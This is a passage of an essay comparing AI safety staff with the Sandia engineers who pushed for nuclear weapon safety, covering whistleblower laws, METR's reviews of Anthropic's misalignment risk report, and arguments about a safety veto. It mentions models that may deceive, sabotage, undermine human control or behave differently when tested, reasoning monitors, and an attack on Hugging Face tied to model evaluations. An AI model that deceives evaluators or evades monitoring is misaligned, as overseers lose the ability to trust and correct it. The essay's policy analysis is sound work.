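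The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem in other work may have to rely on general employment law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and the employee needs evidence of danger. Fowler's 1974 letter would have been a borderline case, because he had not claimed that the bombs were likely to detonate, only that nobody could be sure they were safe.

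SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines, which gives them a reason to promise less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the Preparedness Framework, but in the new one, which the state can enforce, it says only that it "may" seek outside input.

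New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents but apparently has no whistleblower section of its own. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. None of these laws lets an employee stop a release, but they are more useful for getting information to someone who might stop it.

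Before these laws, safety staff protested mainly by resigning. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, had left the month before and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them, but the people who had left had no further say over its next models.

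In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, without having to resign. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Gordon Moe thought Fowler should have gone to Congress instead of to a general, and the employees appealed directly to the government and the public.

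Their managers were fairly receptive. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and by November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing laws that would let the government block risky training. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, since the Hugging Face attack had become public a week before the letter. A public letter also suits a general demand better than it suits a warning about one model, which would probably involve confidential information.

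### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Employees who doubt a risk assessment are in a stronger position if an outsider has checked it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done such checks. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims to support its view that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One claim was that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities. Another was that severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the argument, and the report included that review.

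Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

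The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they had seen only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

The early atomic bombs were safe in a similar way, because crews stored the nuclear material separately. Once the laboratories sealed it inside, safety depended on the switches, and no one tested them in a fire for years. If METR is right, Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they still lack something, and each new model may have more of it.

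The Drell panel's rule on the burden of proof would require Anthropic to show that its models were safe, and the absence of known misalignment would not be enough. Limited capability can count as proof of safety if it can be measured reliably, so METR's doubts about its own methods are more worrying than its criticism of the report. A strict reading of the rule would require Anthropic to restrict its models until the measurements improved.

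Anthropic recommends that the whole industry follow a rule close to the panel's. It says a developer whose models have extensive access and some ability to deceive should make a "strong argument" that the models will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. At first, this argument may rely heavily on the limits of what the models can do. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer normally decide whether its argument is strong enough.

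METR's access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with office space and company computers. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

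Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

Gyges is right about METR's authority. METR cannot stop a model, and Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, which may stay private, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has passed a high threshold and the public report is heavily redacted. But the October review is evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic severely, even in a document that Anthropic could have suppressed. Employees, trustees and legislators can use such criticism. Nobody outside the government could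 have published a similar judgement on the B28 in 1974.

### How far does the Sandia comparison hold?

People who worry about AI have been interested in Peurifoy for years. Some have shared long extracts from Schlosser's book online, and others have studied the campaign for lessons on reducing a catastrophic risk from inside a bureaucracy. The campaign appeals to them because a few experts made the weapons safer without resigning or taking over the institution. However, most of the evidence comes from those experts and their allies, and engineers who eventually won are easier to find out about than those who gave up.

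Sandia's engineers had two advantages that AI safety staff often lack. They could put a circuit board in a fire and show a general what happened to it, and they had a remedy, ENDS, that was ready to install. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Unlike a circuit board, a model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested.

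A manager who doubts an AI safety warning may have better reasons than Cook and Narath had in 1974. They did not dispute Sandia's test results, but today two competent researchers can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is misaligned. If there is no known fix, a safety team may also have nothing to propose except indefinite delay.

The comparison works better for containment and monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. It had failed to apply a partial remedy where it was needed, much as the Air Force kept old bombs on alert after ENDS was available. The records of that attack are about the closest AI safety staff have come to having evidence like the burned circuit board, and OpenAI began to change its practices within weeks. After Thule,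 the Air Force ended airborne alert but kept the same bombs on the ground.

AI safety staff are also freer to leave than Peurifoy was. If he had resigned, he would have lost his clearances and any influence over nuclear weapons. A safety researcher can move to a rival, to METR or to a university and still work on much the same problem. Companies compete for these researchers, so threatening to leave gives them some leverage. But a team that keeps losing its senior members may never have anyone who stays as long as Peurifoy, who needed sixteen years in and around the same job. The head of OpenAI's safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face.

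Many AI employees also own shares in their companies, which could lose value if a model is delayed. Sandia's engineers risked their careers, but they did not stand to lose large sums of money over a retrofit.

### The case against a safety veto

Giving safety staff the power to stop any model would have costs. One is that they would often be wrong. Suppose that two in every 100 proposed releases are truly dangerous, and that a safety team stops 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would then stop

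0.8 × 2 = 1.6 dangerous releases and 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 safe ones.

About 86 per cent of the team's refusals would be mistakes. Managers who saw this record would soon stop trusting the team, even though it caught most of the real dangers.

By the same figures, a veto causes about six mistaken refusals for each dangerous release it prevents, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than six times as much harm as a needless delay. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon meets that test, because a few weeks' delay does little harm by comparison, but one that might give some customers bad tax advice probably doesn't. This supports limiting a veto to catastrophic risks, as the companies' frameworks roughly do, and making refusals temporary.

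Requiring a safety team to approve each model can also make the model's developers feel less responsible for safety. They may begin to treat it as the safety team's problem and concentrate on getting approval. Stevens and Spray left responsibility for safety with Sandia's designers, which was easier because Peurifoy could refuse to sign. The risk seems smallest when a team without authority finds the faults and a separate person or committee can stop the release. On paper, OpenAI's rules provide for roughly this arrangement.

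Competition is the objection to pausing that AI companies take most seriously. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose influence over policy and access to the advanced models it needs for safety research. Strategic Air Command could have made a similar argument for keeping its bombers on alert while the Soviet Union kept its forces ready.

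This may well be true of a long pause by one company, but every leading developer can say the same about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. The argument is also a weak reason to refuse a short delay or a safeguard that costs little. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after models misbehaved. They didn't have to wait for a law or their rivals' permission, and both are still among the leaders.
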